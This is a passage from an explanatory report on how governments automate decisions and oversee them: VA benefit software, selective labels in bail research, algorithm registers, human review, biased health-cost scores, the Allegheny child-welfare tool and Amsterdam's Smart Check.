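That result came from a topic model, which counts words and so can't tell "the mother hit the child" from "the child hit the mother". A current language model can, and might predict better from the same notes, but it would not fix the problems in the records. The notes contain what one caseworker saw and thought worth writing down, and caseworkers also use them as evidence for their own recommendation to the court. A model that predicted the court's decision well might only be detecting which way the caseworker was leaning. Some scores were also missing because a parent refused the questionnaire, was in hospital or prison, or couldn't be found, so the files may be least complete for the families in the most trouble.

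Social work agencies have since also begun using language models to write notes. In September 2024 the Guardian reported that seven English councils were using Magic Notes, an app on social workers' phones that records meetings, drafts letters and suggests actions. This use is less ambitious than prediction, but it records conversations that previously survived only in a caseworker's summary.

### Is the advantage of digitized decisions fading?

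An optimist can point to Nevada, where nobody had to convert testimony into database fields. A state with good audio recordings and no database could in principle take the same approach. If Nevada is typical, an agency can now choose a decision to automate because it suits software, and deal with the records afterwards.

Testing a system in advance still requires old cases, as it did in Nevada. An agency without an archive could start using a language model on new cases, but it would not know how often the drafts were wrong. It could find out by having staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the drafts. Five hundred cases at three hours each would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person, and would be enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. A digital archive therefore matters less for testing than it did, if the agency is willing to do this work. The AAA's wish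 for another large data set suggests that institutions still prefer to start where someone has already done it.

A more pessimistic view is that institutions will record more of what people say and do so that software can use it. The same selection would then happen earlier, when someone decides which conversations to record and which documents people must hand in. The AAA's tool is a mild example. It relies on "structured submissions" (American Arbitration Association, *The AAA AI Arbitrator*), so the parties do some of the organizing that an agency's clerks would once have done. Nevada's tool covers only people who appeal, since claimants who give up after the first refusal never have a hearing to transcribe.

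There is still little evidence that institutions record in order to automate. Police departments bought body cameras years before Draft One existed, largely to hold officers and the public to account, so the software was built for records that already existed. Axon sells both the cameras and Draft One, so this is also a case of a vendor adding a product. Magic Notes and the US Social Security Administration's new hearing recorder are better examples of recording in order to automate, because the recording and the software arrived together. But their aim was to save staff from typing, and nobody has shown that the agencies using them meant to automate the decisions themselves.

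The tools may change behaviour without any such plan. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024), an Associated Press story about Draft One, already described AI reports as changing how police respond to crimes. Because the program uses only sound, an officer who wants the draft to mention a knife on the kitchen table has a reason to say "there's a knife on the table" while the camera is running. The recording would include that remark even if there was no knife.

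## What do overseers see, and what do they miss?

If an officer mentions a knife aloud so that the software picks it up, a supervisor or a court will later check the report against that same recording. Inspectors, auditors, judges, legislators and journalists oversee automated decisions mainly through records that the agency keeps. Those records can mislead even when every entry is accurate, because the cases in them are rarely a random sample.

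### When software takes the easy cases

Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims a year, 600 of them easy and 400 hard. Staff get 5% of the easy claims wrong and 20% of the hard ones. The agency then gives the easy claims to software, which gets 8% of them wrong, and staff keep the hard ones.

| Errors per year | Easy claims (600) | Hard claims (400) | All claims (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 30 (5%) | 80 (20%) | 110 (11%) |
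| Software decides easy claims | 48 (8%) | 80 (20%) | 128 (12.8%) |

An annual report would show an error rate of 8% for the software and 20% for the staff. The software's rate is also lower than the 11% that staff averaged when they decided every claim. Yet the agency now makes 18 more errors a year. The fair comparison is between the software's 8% and the 5% error rate staff had on easy claims, but nobody can make it after the switch because staff no longer decide those claims.

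With 600 fewer claims to handle, staff could spend longer on the remaining 400 hard cases, and the total number of errors would fall if their error rate on those dropped below 15.5%. This common argument for automation is reasonable, but it depends on the agency keeping the staff.

The Department of Veterans Affairs uses software that can grant survivors' claims but never refuse them, so it grants 100% of the claims it decides and every refusal comes from staff. Staff receive every claim that fails one of the software's rules, so someone who compared the two grant rates might wrongly think the staff were harsh.

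Comparisons of speed have the same weakness. In February 2022, VA's managers agreed to compare how long automated and ordinary claims took, but VA OIG, the department's inspector general, found that they had not made any office responsible for the comparison. VA OIG recommended a measure that compares the two processes directly.

To compare automated and staff decisions fairly, an agency can leave a random share of the easy claims with staff, then have reviewers check a random sample from each group without knowing who decided which claim. By the usual statistical standards, telling an 8% error rate from a 5% one takes about 1,050 claims from each group. A large benefits agency could collect that many quickly, but the agency in the example would need more than three years. VA's blood pressure project, with 183 completed claims, was far too small to detect a difference of this size.

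### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a court releases 70 of 100 defendants before trial and the police rearrest 14 of them, a rate of 20%. Nobody knows how many of the 30 defendants kept in jail would have been rearrested if released. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 14%, if none would have been, to 44%, if all 30 would have been. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes could be observed. The 20% figure is right for all 100 only if the jailed defendants were no riskier than the released ones, which would mean that the judge's choices were no better than chance.

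In the United States, the defendant's money also affects which outcomes are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a process in which the judge decides whether to set bail and how much, the defendant pays or does not, and only a defendant who gets out can miss a hearing or commit a crime in the community. Two people with the same charge and the same bail may differ only in their savings, and the court will learn the outcome only for the one who could pay.

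Medical researchers call this fault verification bias and have long studied it. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, a study of a cheaper screening test will include few of the sick people the screening test missed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper about predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, cites 1983 work on this bias.

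Missing outcomes hide one kind of mistake from overseers almost completely. No document records the mistake when a court jails someone who would have come back for trial, whereas there is an arrest report and perhaps a newspaper story when a court releases someone who then commits a crime.

Records of past help can also mislead. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employment office that used to offer extra support to people at risk of long-term unemployment. If the support worked, the office's files show many of those people finding jobs, so a model trained on the files will underestimate the risk for similar people. The office might then withdraw the support that had helped them.

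*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so the judges' defendants are alike on average. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and the police rearrest 18 of them. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100, and the police rearrest 14. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes they know, and have the program pick the 20 it rates riskiest. Removing those 20 leaves 70 releases, the same number as the stricter judge. If the police rearrested only 9 of those 70, the program did better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

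The method works only if the court assigns cases at random and the judges differ in leniency. It can't test the program on defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail. If the lenient judge handled few cases, the estimate is imprecise.

Kleinberg and the same co-authors applied the idea to bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that a program could cut pretrial misconduct, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people with no more misconduct. These figures come from a simulation in which the court follows the program, but the judge in the Wisconsin trial of risk scores often did not. They also assume that misconduct is the main thing a judge should care about, but a judge may correctly predict that a defendant is risky and release her anyway because she has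 small children at home.

Later researchers have tried to replace contraction with more rigorous methods. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and treats the choice of judge as a natural experiment. The judge affects a defendant's chance of release but not who the defendant is, so differences between judges' results provide information about the people in jail. An older method fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that the kinds of cases many decision-makers consistently reject would have turned out badly. This is risky because decision-makers can also agree because they share a prejudice.

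A randomized trial needs fewer assumptions if the question is only whether a tool improves decisions. Suppose police would rearrest U of every 100 defendants if the court released them all. Nobody knows U, but if researchers randomly choose which cases come with a risk score, U is the same on average in cases with and without the score.

- Without the score, the judge jails 30 people, and the police rearrest 14 of the other 70. The judge therefore wrongly released 14 people and wrongly jailed 44 − U, which makes 58 − U mistakes.
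- With the score, the judge jails 35 people, and the police rearrest 12 of the other 65. The judge wrongly released 12 people and wrongly jailed 47 − U, which makes 59 − U mistakes.

The judge makes one more mistake with the score whatever U is, because U cancels out. The 2024 analysis of the Wisconsin trial, which found that the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, relies on the same kind of cancellation. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits its developers with clarifying and improving on the earlier heuristics. But the arithmetic treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a wrongful release counts double, the totals become 72 − U without the score and 71 − U with it, and the score looks slightly better.

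An agency can find some of the missing outcomes directly by investigating a random sample of cases, as the Internal Revenue Service does when it audits randomly chosen tax returns. A benefits agency could reopen a random sample of refused claims and collect full evidence on them. Courts can't easily do the same, because few people would accept a judge releasing defendants at random to improve the data. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues say that ethical limits and limited resources often rule out randomized studies in public services.

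### Reviews that miss the errors in front of them

Reviewers can also miss errors when everything they need is on file. In VA's blood pressure project, software listed each veteran's readings on a summary sheet. VA began an internal review of these sheets in June 2022, covering 167 of the 183 claims. The reviewers reported 100% accuracy, even for sheets that VA OIG found faulty. A contractor who had checked 37 sheets by January 2023 found errors on all of them.

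Managers in the automation office had documents describing problems with the sheets as early as January 2022, but did not question the perfect score. They later couldn't explain the score, although one suggested that the reviewers lacked expertise in automation. If the reviewers started from the sheet, they may also have overlooked missing readings, because they could confirm that each listed reading existed but would have had to search the veteran's whole file to notice one left out. This doesn't explain how anyone passed a reading dated 1902, if the internal team reviewed that sheet.

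The internal review did not cover the decisions themselves. For those, VA relied on its ordinary quality checks, which draw claims at random from the whole caseload. Only three of the 183 decisions were checked, and reviewers found no errors in them. At the error rate that the inspectors found, 16 decisions in 60, three random checks would find no errors 39% of the time, so the clean result was very weak evidence that the decisions were accurate. Ten checks would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Random sampling from the whole caseload works well for common claims but picks very few from a small new system, which therefore needs its own sample.

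Reviews of survivors' claims had a different weakness, in the questions reviewers had to answer. VA staff use one checklist for claims that people decide and another for claims that software decides. With the first, reviewers check whether the decision summarizes the evidence completely and whether staff researched the claim properly. With the second, according to VA OIG, they mainly check whether the software misread a document, broke one of its own rules or wrongly granted a claim because of a defect. Software can pass all these checks and still send out letters that break the law. Nearly all the decisions in the inspectors' review period had such faults, yet the reviews VA carried out after changing the system or spotting a trend led to no recommendations for improving it in that period.

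VA accepted the recommendation to revise the checklist but objected to any suggestion that the two checklists should be identical. The inspectors replied that they wanted equal scrutiny, not identical forms. VA's objection is reasonable, because a program can fail in ways a person doesn't, such as reading an oxygen level as a blood pressure. But a survivor needs the same information in the letter whether a person or a program wrote it.

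Congress also had an incomplete picture. A 2022 law required VA to submit a plan for modernizing its computer systems and explain how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA sent the plan in 2023 and a supplement in 2024. Neither document disclosed that software already granted some survivors' claims with no human involvement. The inspectors told VA to ask its lawyers whether the plan complied with the law, and VA said it was considering its next steps.

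The blood pressure inspection succeeded partly because the system saved every summary sheet in the veteran's electronic folder. Inspectors could compare the sheet with the treatment records and the final rating to find where an error had started. Nobody can do this with a police report if the software deleted the first draft. Drafts cost very little to store, and an agency that discards them loses evidence of how its staff and software interact.

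### What public registers list

Governments have begun to publish lists of the algorithms they use. In Britain, public bodies fill in a standard form, explained in the government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). On it, they describe what the tool does, how staff did the work before, which alternatives the body considered, how people review the results, how many decisions the tool makes and how well its model performs.

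The form is for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or that interact with the public directly. A program that turns handwriting into text for an archive would not normally count. It might count if a department used it to read paper application forms, because it could misread some people's handwriting and so affect whose applications succeed. The government thus recognizes that digitizing records can change a decision before anyone automates it.

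The register grew slowly at first. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it, but about a year later *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, counted only 47 records. The government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 by May 2025, and the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* reported 125 by April 2026. By then departments had published records for every tool in scope that they had identified as of March 2025, as the government had promised. The promise did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments.

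Even a complete set of records would not let a reader make the comparison in the table above. In the guidance's example, a fictional council that uses software to allocate school places lists fewer errors as a benefit, but gives no error rate for its old spreadsheets or for the admissions that staff still handle by hand. A real department could fill in the form the same way. Like the fictional council, it could report how often staff overrode the software and how many appeals succeeded, but both numbers depend on someone noticing an error.

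Like the US federal inventories, the British register leaves out decisions that nobody has automated. Departments do not publish their records of tools that never reach a pilot, and no one writes a record for a decision that stayed on paper. The Dutch national algorithm register, opened in December 2022, is also a list of systems.

Outsiders have found gaps in what the government discloses about its automated systems. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) uses a separate register kept by the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, which listed at least 55 automated systems in government. For at least 29 of them, the developer was undisclosed or unknown. One tool helps immigration officers choose which cases to act on, using nationality, age and another legally protected characteristic that the government blacked out when it released the documents. Departments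 can have good reasons for secrecy, since people might change their behaviour to avoid a fraud check. But a court can't easily judge whether a rule discriminates without knowing what information the rule uses.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want the government to assess a system's impact before using it, and to give courts an audit of the system when someone challenges it. Publishing requirements alone may achieve little. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but a year later the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies had not made theirs easy to find or informative.

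A register organized by type of decision would help overseers more than a longer list of tools. For each type, the agency would publish how many decisions it makes a year, what share software handles, and the error rates in random samples of the decisions software handles and those it doesn't. Most agencies already know the first two figures, but measuring the error rates would take staff time.

### Whether human review catches the errors

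Many rules for public algorithms depend on a person checking the result. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do the checking expected of them, and that the promise of a check makes it easier to adopt faulty tools and to blame front-line staff when those tools fail. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and let the public review that case before going ahead.

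The evidence in Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' review mostly supports the first objection, though people make opposite mistakes. Some accept a program's suggestions too readily, which researchers call automation bias, and others reject good suggestions, especially after seeing the program make a mistake. At a child welfare hotline, less experienced workers relied on a risk score more than senior ones did. Letting people adjust a program's recommendations made them more willing to use it but tended to make decisions less accurate.

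Agencies sometimes acknowledge the problem. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a tool that suggests a medical match for people claiming a sickness benefit, and an employee then reviews the case. According to Computer Weekly, the department accepts in its risk assessment that the review could become less meaningful if the employee simply takes the suggestion.

VA's lawyers were not worried about relying on a single blood pressure reading, partly because employees had to review all the evidence in the file "meticulously", whatever the summary sheet contained. Employees told the inspectors there was a risk that they would use only the sheet. The sheet saves them little work if they search the whole file, but if they don't, the safeguard the lawyers relied on is missing. Any tool meant to save reading time has this problem if it is safe only when someone does the reading anyway.

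Staff cuts make human oversight harder. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only on well-protected networks, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's remarks came from IT and security work, so they don't show that any agency has stopped reviewing benefit decisions.

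The time needed for review helps explain Rojas's view. Checking 100,000 automated decisions for ten minutes each takes about 16,700 hours, or almost ten years of work for one person. Checking a random sample of 1,000 takes about four weeks and gives a more reliable error rate than 100,000 hurried approvals would. But sampling doesn't help a claimant whose wrong decision falls outside the sample, so the agency still needs an appeal process that people can understand and use. When reviewers find a faulty rule, the agency also needs to correct every affected case, not just the sampled ones.

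### What digital records reveal

The comparison so far has unfairly favored human decisions, because many of their faults were harder to see when records were on paper. The best-known example is disability decisions by administrative judges at the US Social Security Administration. David Freeman Engstrom, who led a survey of AI in federal agencies, told Federal News Network that some judges granted benefits 5% of the time and others 95%, although the agency assigns cases at random.

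Chance can't explain such a gap. If a typical judge decided 500 claims a year and granted half, chance would keep nearly every judge's grant rate between about 43% and 57%. If claims are randomly allocated only within each local office, judges in different regions see different claimants, but the regional differences would have to be enormous to explain the gap. The economist Mullainathan describes a similar inconsistency in criminal courts, where judges differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant and one judge can vary from day to day.

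With paper files, counting how many claims each judge granted would have taken months of clerical work. A case system that stores the judge's name and the result for every claim can produce the count with a short query. It also gives inspectors the complete list of decisions they need to draw a random sample.

Automated rules are also easier to test than people. An auditor can run the same claim through a program twice, changing only the claimant's age, and see whether the result differs. This test doesn't work on a judge who remembers the first case.

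This is a strong argument for digitizing files but a weaker one for automating decisions. The Social Security Administration's judges still decide every claim that reaches a hearing, and their records exposed the disparity between strict and lenient judges without any software making the decisions. If the agency automated those decisions with a program trained on past ones, the program would learn a mixture of both kinds of judge. The disparity would disappear from the statistics, along with the evidence that something was wrong.

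The 5% and 95% figures also don't show which judges are wrong. The strict judge may be refusing people who can't work, or the lenient one may be paying people who can. To find out, the agency would need several experienced reviewers to independently decide each claim in a random sample of both judges' files, without knowing the original decisions. If the reviewers disagreed with each other as much as the judges do, the rules or the evidence would be more at fault than either judge.

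## Which values are built in, and which are left out?

Two judges can disagree about a disability claim because one may worry most about paying people who could work, and the other about refusing people who can't. An agency that hands part of such a decision to software has to choose what the software should optimize, and the easiest things to choose are those the agency already records. A case system stores dates, amounts and outcomes but usually has no field for mercy, need or whether people felt heard, so it is easier to design a program for speed, consistency, accurate payments or few rearrests.

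Developers of a trained model choose which values to build in when they pick the label, because anything the label leaves out has no influence on training. Suppose an official accepts a late claim because the claimant was caring for a dying parent, but the file shows only a late date and an accepted claim. A model trained on such files can learn that some late claims succeed, but it can't learn why this one did. Hearings are even harder to represent, since the file may show that one took place but not whether anybody listened.

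Software that follows written rules has a similar limit, because it can only weigh facts that someone entered. Examples include missed court dates in American pretrial scores and the yes-or-no entry for a victim's distress in Malaysian sentencing. But an agency can build in a value that no data field records by limiting what the software may do. The US Department of Veterans Affairs did this when it let a program grant survivors' claims but never refuse them.

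### Health costs and health needs

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using its scores, the data behind them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

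The software used insurance claims, without race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust of the health system.

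Two patients with the same illnesses might cost $9,000 and $7,200 a year because the second can't get time off work to see specialists. Ranking them by a perfect prediction of cost would put the first patient down as needier. Greater accuracy would not help the second patient, because the prediction of her cost is already correct.

When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score that treated equally sick patients equally, the Black share of patients whom the hospital automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The Black share of the highest-risk patients was 14.1% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year.

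Both labels came from existing records, so cost was not the only choice the records allowed, just as overclaimed credits were not the only thing the Internal Revenue Service could have looked for in its records. The whole industry predicted cost, and saving money was one purpose of the programmes. Billing records also give one dollar figure for every patient, whereas someone has to decide which illnesses to count. The illness label is also flawed, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnosis.

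The manufacturer confirmed in national data on more than 3.5 million patients that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It worked with the researchers on a new label that combined cost and health, which reduced this bias by 84%.

### Removal from home and harm to children

When Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, asked for proposals in 2014, it already had a data warehouse linking records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other public services. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it wanted to know how predictive models could make better use of those data. The records explanation predicts this order, in which an institution has the data first and then looks for a use.

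State law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse. When a report alleges neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate, and they make more than 80 such decisions a day. Before 2016, screeners could search the data warehouse but had little time or guidance for it. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The model supplied those risk ratings, so the comparison assumes the ratings were right.

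Since August 2016 the model has estimated the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years. The developers first built it from nearly 77,000 past reports and about 800 recorded facts, which did not include race. The software converts each child's estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. In recent versions, an investigation is the default when that score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, though supervisors often override this default. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

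The county's web page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of harm, but the data count only removals as harm, and officials and a judge decide those. If nobody notices that a child is being hurt, the child isn't removed and the data show no harm. If a court removes a child partly because the family has nowhere to live, the data show the same outcome as for a child removed because of a beating. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that prediction because repeated reports could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

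Choosing which facts to use also involved values. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of an earlier version, notes that the warehouse covers people who use public services. A parent who uses a county clinic leaves an entry, while one who pays a private therapist probably doesn't. The model also used facts that a family can never change, such as whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail. That was true of 65% of reports involving Black households and 40% of the others. Under the household rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of others as high-risk.

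When the auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation records, its accuracy fell from 0.739 to 0.737, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With so little accuracy at stake, whether an old probation record should count against a family was a question of policy. In a footnote, the developers had called their threshold for selecting facts in the first version "rather arbitrary".

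Nearly all the recorded facts concern families' problems. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at an agency in the Midwest and argued in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* that child welfare algorithms focus on families' deficits and neglect their strengths. A grandmother next door who takes the children in whenever things go badly may be the best reason to leave a family alone, but the records are unlikely to have a field for her.

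Despite these flaws, the tool may have improved on what screeners did before. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared about 80,000 neglect reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, screeners were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. That gap shrank by about 3 points, and the racial gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%. The result for removals held when the researchers used abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, as a comparison group.

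A dismissed report counted as a mistake if a child from that household entered foster care within six months. Such mistakes fell from 15 to 12 per 1,000 reports for white children and from 30 to 27 for Black children. Investigations that led to no foster placement fell from 428 to 412 per 1,000 reports involving Black children, but became more common among reports with the highest scores.

Two of the three authors built the tool under contract to the county. Their measure of a mistake is close to the outcome the tool predicts, so it mainly shows that decisions moved towards the tool's target. A randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado, gives better evidence. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that fewer children there went to hospital with injuries when screeners had access to a similar score. Injury is much closer to what people care about than removal. But only 4% of the children in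 the Larimer system were Black, so the trial is weak evidence about racial gaps.

Ten years after the launch, Allegheny County still describes the tool as supporting its screeners. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports that Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon shut down similar programmes over poor results or racial bias. By 2024, though, Allegheny's review listed Los Angeles County among the places using such a tool.

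### Overpaid benefits and unclaimed ones

Benefit agencies overpay some people and pay nothing to others who qualify but never apply. When staff review a claim and find an overpayment, the result can become a training label for the next model. People who never applied have no claim to review, so the agency has no record of the benefits they missed.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has staff who check Universal Credit claims for overpayments. It also estimated that up to 880,000 households entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for older people on low incomes, were not claiming it in 2021–22. It had to base this estimate partly on household surveys, and its figures for that year did not cover unclaimed Universal Credit.

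Missing records explain only part of this difference. The department already pays most of these people a state pension and knows where they live. After ministers limited a winter heating payment mainly to pensioners on Pension Credit and similar benefits, the department wrote in autumn 2024 to about 120,000 pensioner households that were getting help with their rent and might qualify for Pension Credit. It could have sent such letters years earlier. Budgets are the more obvious explanation, because stopping an overpayment saves the department money and a successful letter costs it money. The United States has a similar problem. *Four ways agencies can enhance their public benefit infrastructure* (Levinson, 2026) describes public benefit systems there as "under-delivering" and suggests better use of data as one remedy.

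Since about 2010, France's family benefit funds have used a risk score based partly on income data to choose which households to check for overpayments. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, objects that a low or unstable income raises a household's score, and in October 2024 it and 14 other organizations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the practice. The funds also use income data to help claimants avoid mistakes. Since March 2025 they have used the wages employers report each month to pre-fill the income declarations that people on two benefits submit every three months, and claimants check the amounts. This can prevent a mistake before the payment, whereas Robodebt used income data to demand money back years later.

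A French claimant still has to apply, and the government's statisticians estimated that about a third of the households entitled to the basic minimum income did not claim it in 2018. In the Netherlands, registering a birth starts the application for child benefit. All these systems depend on existing records, so they differ in what each government wanted from those records.

### Laws written to fit the data

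Governments can also change a rule so that the available data are enough to apply it, as the Netherlands did with traffic fines. Denmark made this a general policy. In 2018 its parliamentary parties agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", and since that July ministries have had to consider this when drafting bills. The policy has seven principles, including simple and clear rules, shared definitions that let authorities reuse each other's data, and support for automated processing. The guidance recommends objective criteria over an official's judgment, but leaves room for judgment where a case requires it.

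The American tax credit for low-paid workers depends on where a child lived for most of the year. A digital-ready version might instead depend on whether the register listed the child at the claimant's address on 1 July. That rule would be cheap to apply and easy to understand, and nobody would need school letters to prove where a child lived. But it would deny the credit to a grandmother who took the child in without updating the register, and might pay a parent who had moved out.

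The policy makes it harder to separate good records from clear rules as explanations for automation. If ministries write new rules around existing registers, good records will themselves make a decision suitable for software. But Danish ministers have to put the new rule before parliament, where members can argue about the grandmother. In Allegheny County, developers settled comparable questions while building a model.

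### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few governments have tried harder than Amsterdam to build a fair welfare algorithm. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the attempt. The city wanted a program called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation if they might contain errors or fraud.

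The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so the developers gave some past cases more weight in training until the gap nearly disappeared.

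In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project after spending about €500,000. One likely cause of the poor results is that the training cases came from past investigations, which are not a random sample of applicants, so making the model fair on those cases could not guarantee that it would be fair on new ones.

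Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check before the trial. Its members objected to the program's purpose, because they did not want the city to begin by treating applicants as suspects. Developers can calculate whether a program wrongly flags two groups at the same rate, and the city did so carefully. But equal rates would not have resolved the council's objection, because the program would still have treated applicants as suspects.

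Parents, lawyers and social workers in Allegheny County raised a similar objection. In seven discussions that researchers held with 35 people, some said the money spent on predictive models would do more good if the county gave it to families. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that the participants' concerns did not appear justified and that they had not seen evidence of smaller racial gaps. This is a fair reply to the charge of racism, but it doesn't address the objection about money.

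### Do people build in better values?

Human discretion also reflects values, and they are harder to inspect. Before the Allegheny tool was introduced, screeners were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child at the same risk of later foster placement. Afterwards the gap was 6 to 7 points, and screeners also differed less from each other. The earlier gap didn't come from a written rule, so people couldn't object to it as they later objected to the model's use of probation records. Consistency is itself a value, because families in the same situation deserve the same treatment.

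People who review software's suggestions do not reliably supply the values that a label leaves out. In the hospital study, doctors could review the suggestions and had information about patients that the software lacked. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the group 18.3% Black, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9% Black. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias.

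*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman 2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. Relying on their own judgment lets caseworkers consider circumstances that the data has no field for, but it also leaves room for any prejudices they have.

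Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) think that comparing software with fallible people holds developers to too low a standard. In *Against Predictive Optimization* they examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that eight prominent examples, including the Allegheny tool, share flaws that redesign can't easily remove. The outcome a system is trained to predict rarely matches the one people care about. Even an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, since knowing that a family is at risk does not show that an investigation will help. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, rather than critics having to prove that it is.

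Their objection to labels clearly applies in Allegheny County. Their doubt about whether predictions lead to better decisions is weaker there, because the Colorado trial found fewer injured children, though one trial in another county is limited evidence. Screeners who work without a score also guess at a family's future, and nobody can examine what they are trying to predict. Still, a county that adopts a model applies one set of choices to every family at once, which is a good reason to demand evidence beforehand. The argument does not apply to Dutch child benefit or the French forms, which don't predict anyone's behaviour.

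An agency can also pay to have its records reflect a neglected value. Saxena and Guha spent two years at a child welfare agency where faulty algorithms left caseworkers with the extra work of repairing the results. They also describe a simple tool there that organized caseworkers' decisions around trauma, meaning the lasting effects of what a child had lived through. It led to better outcomes, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.
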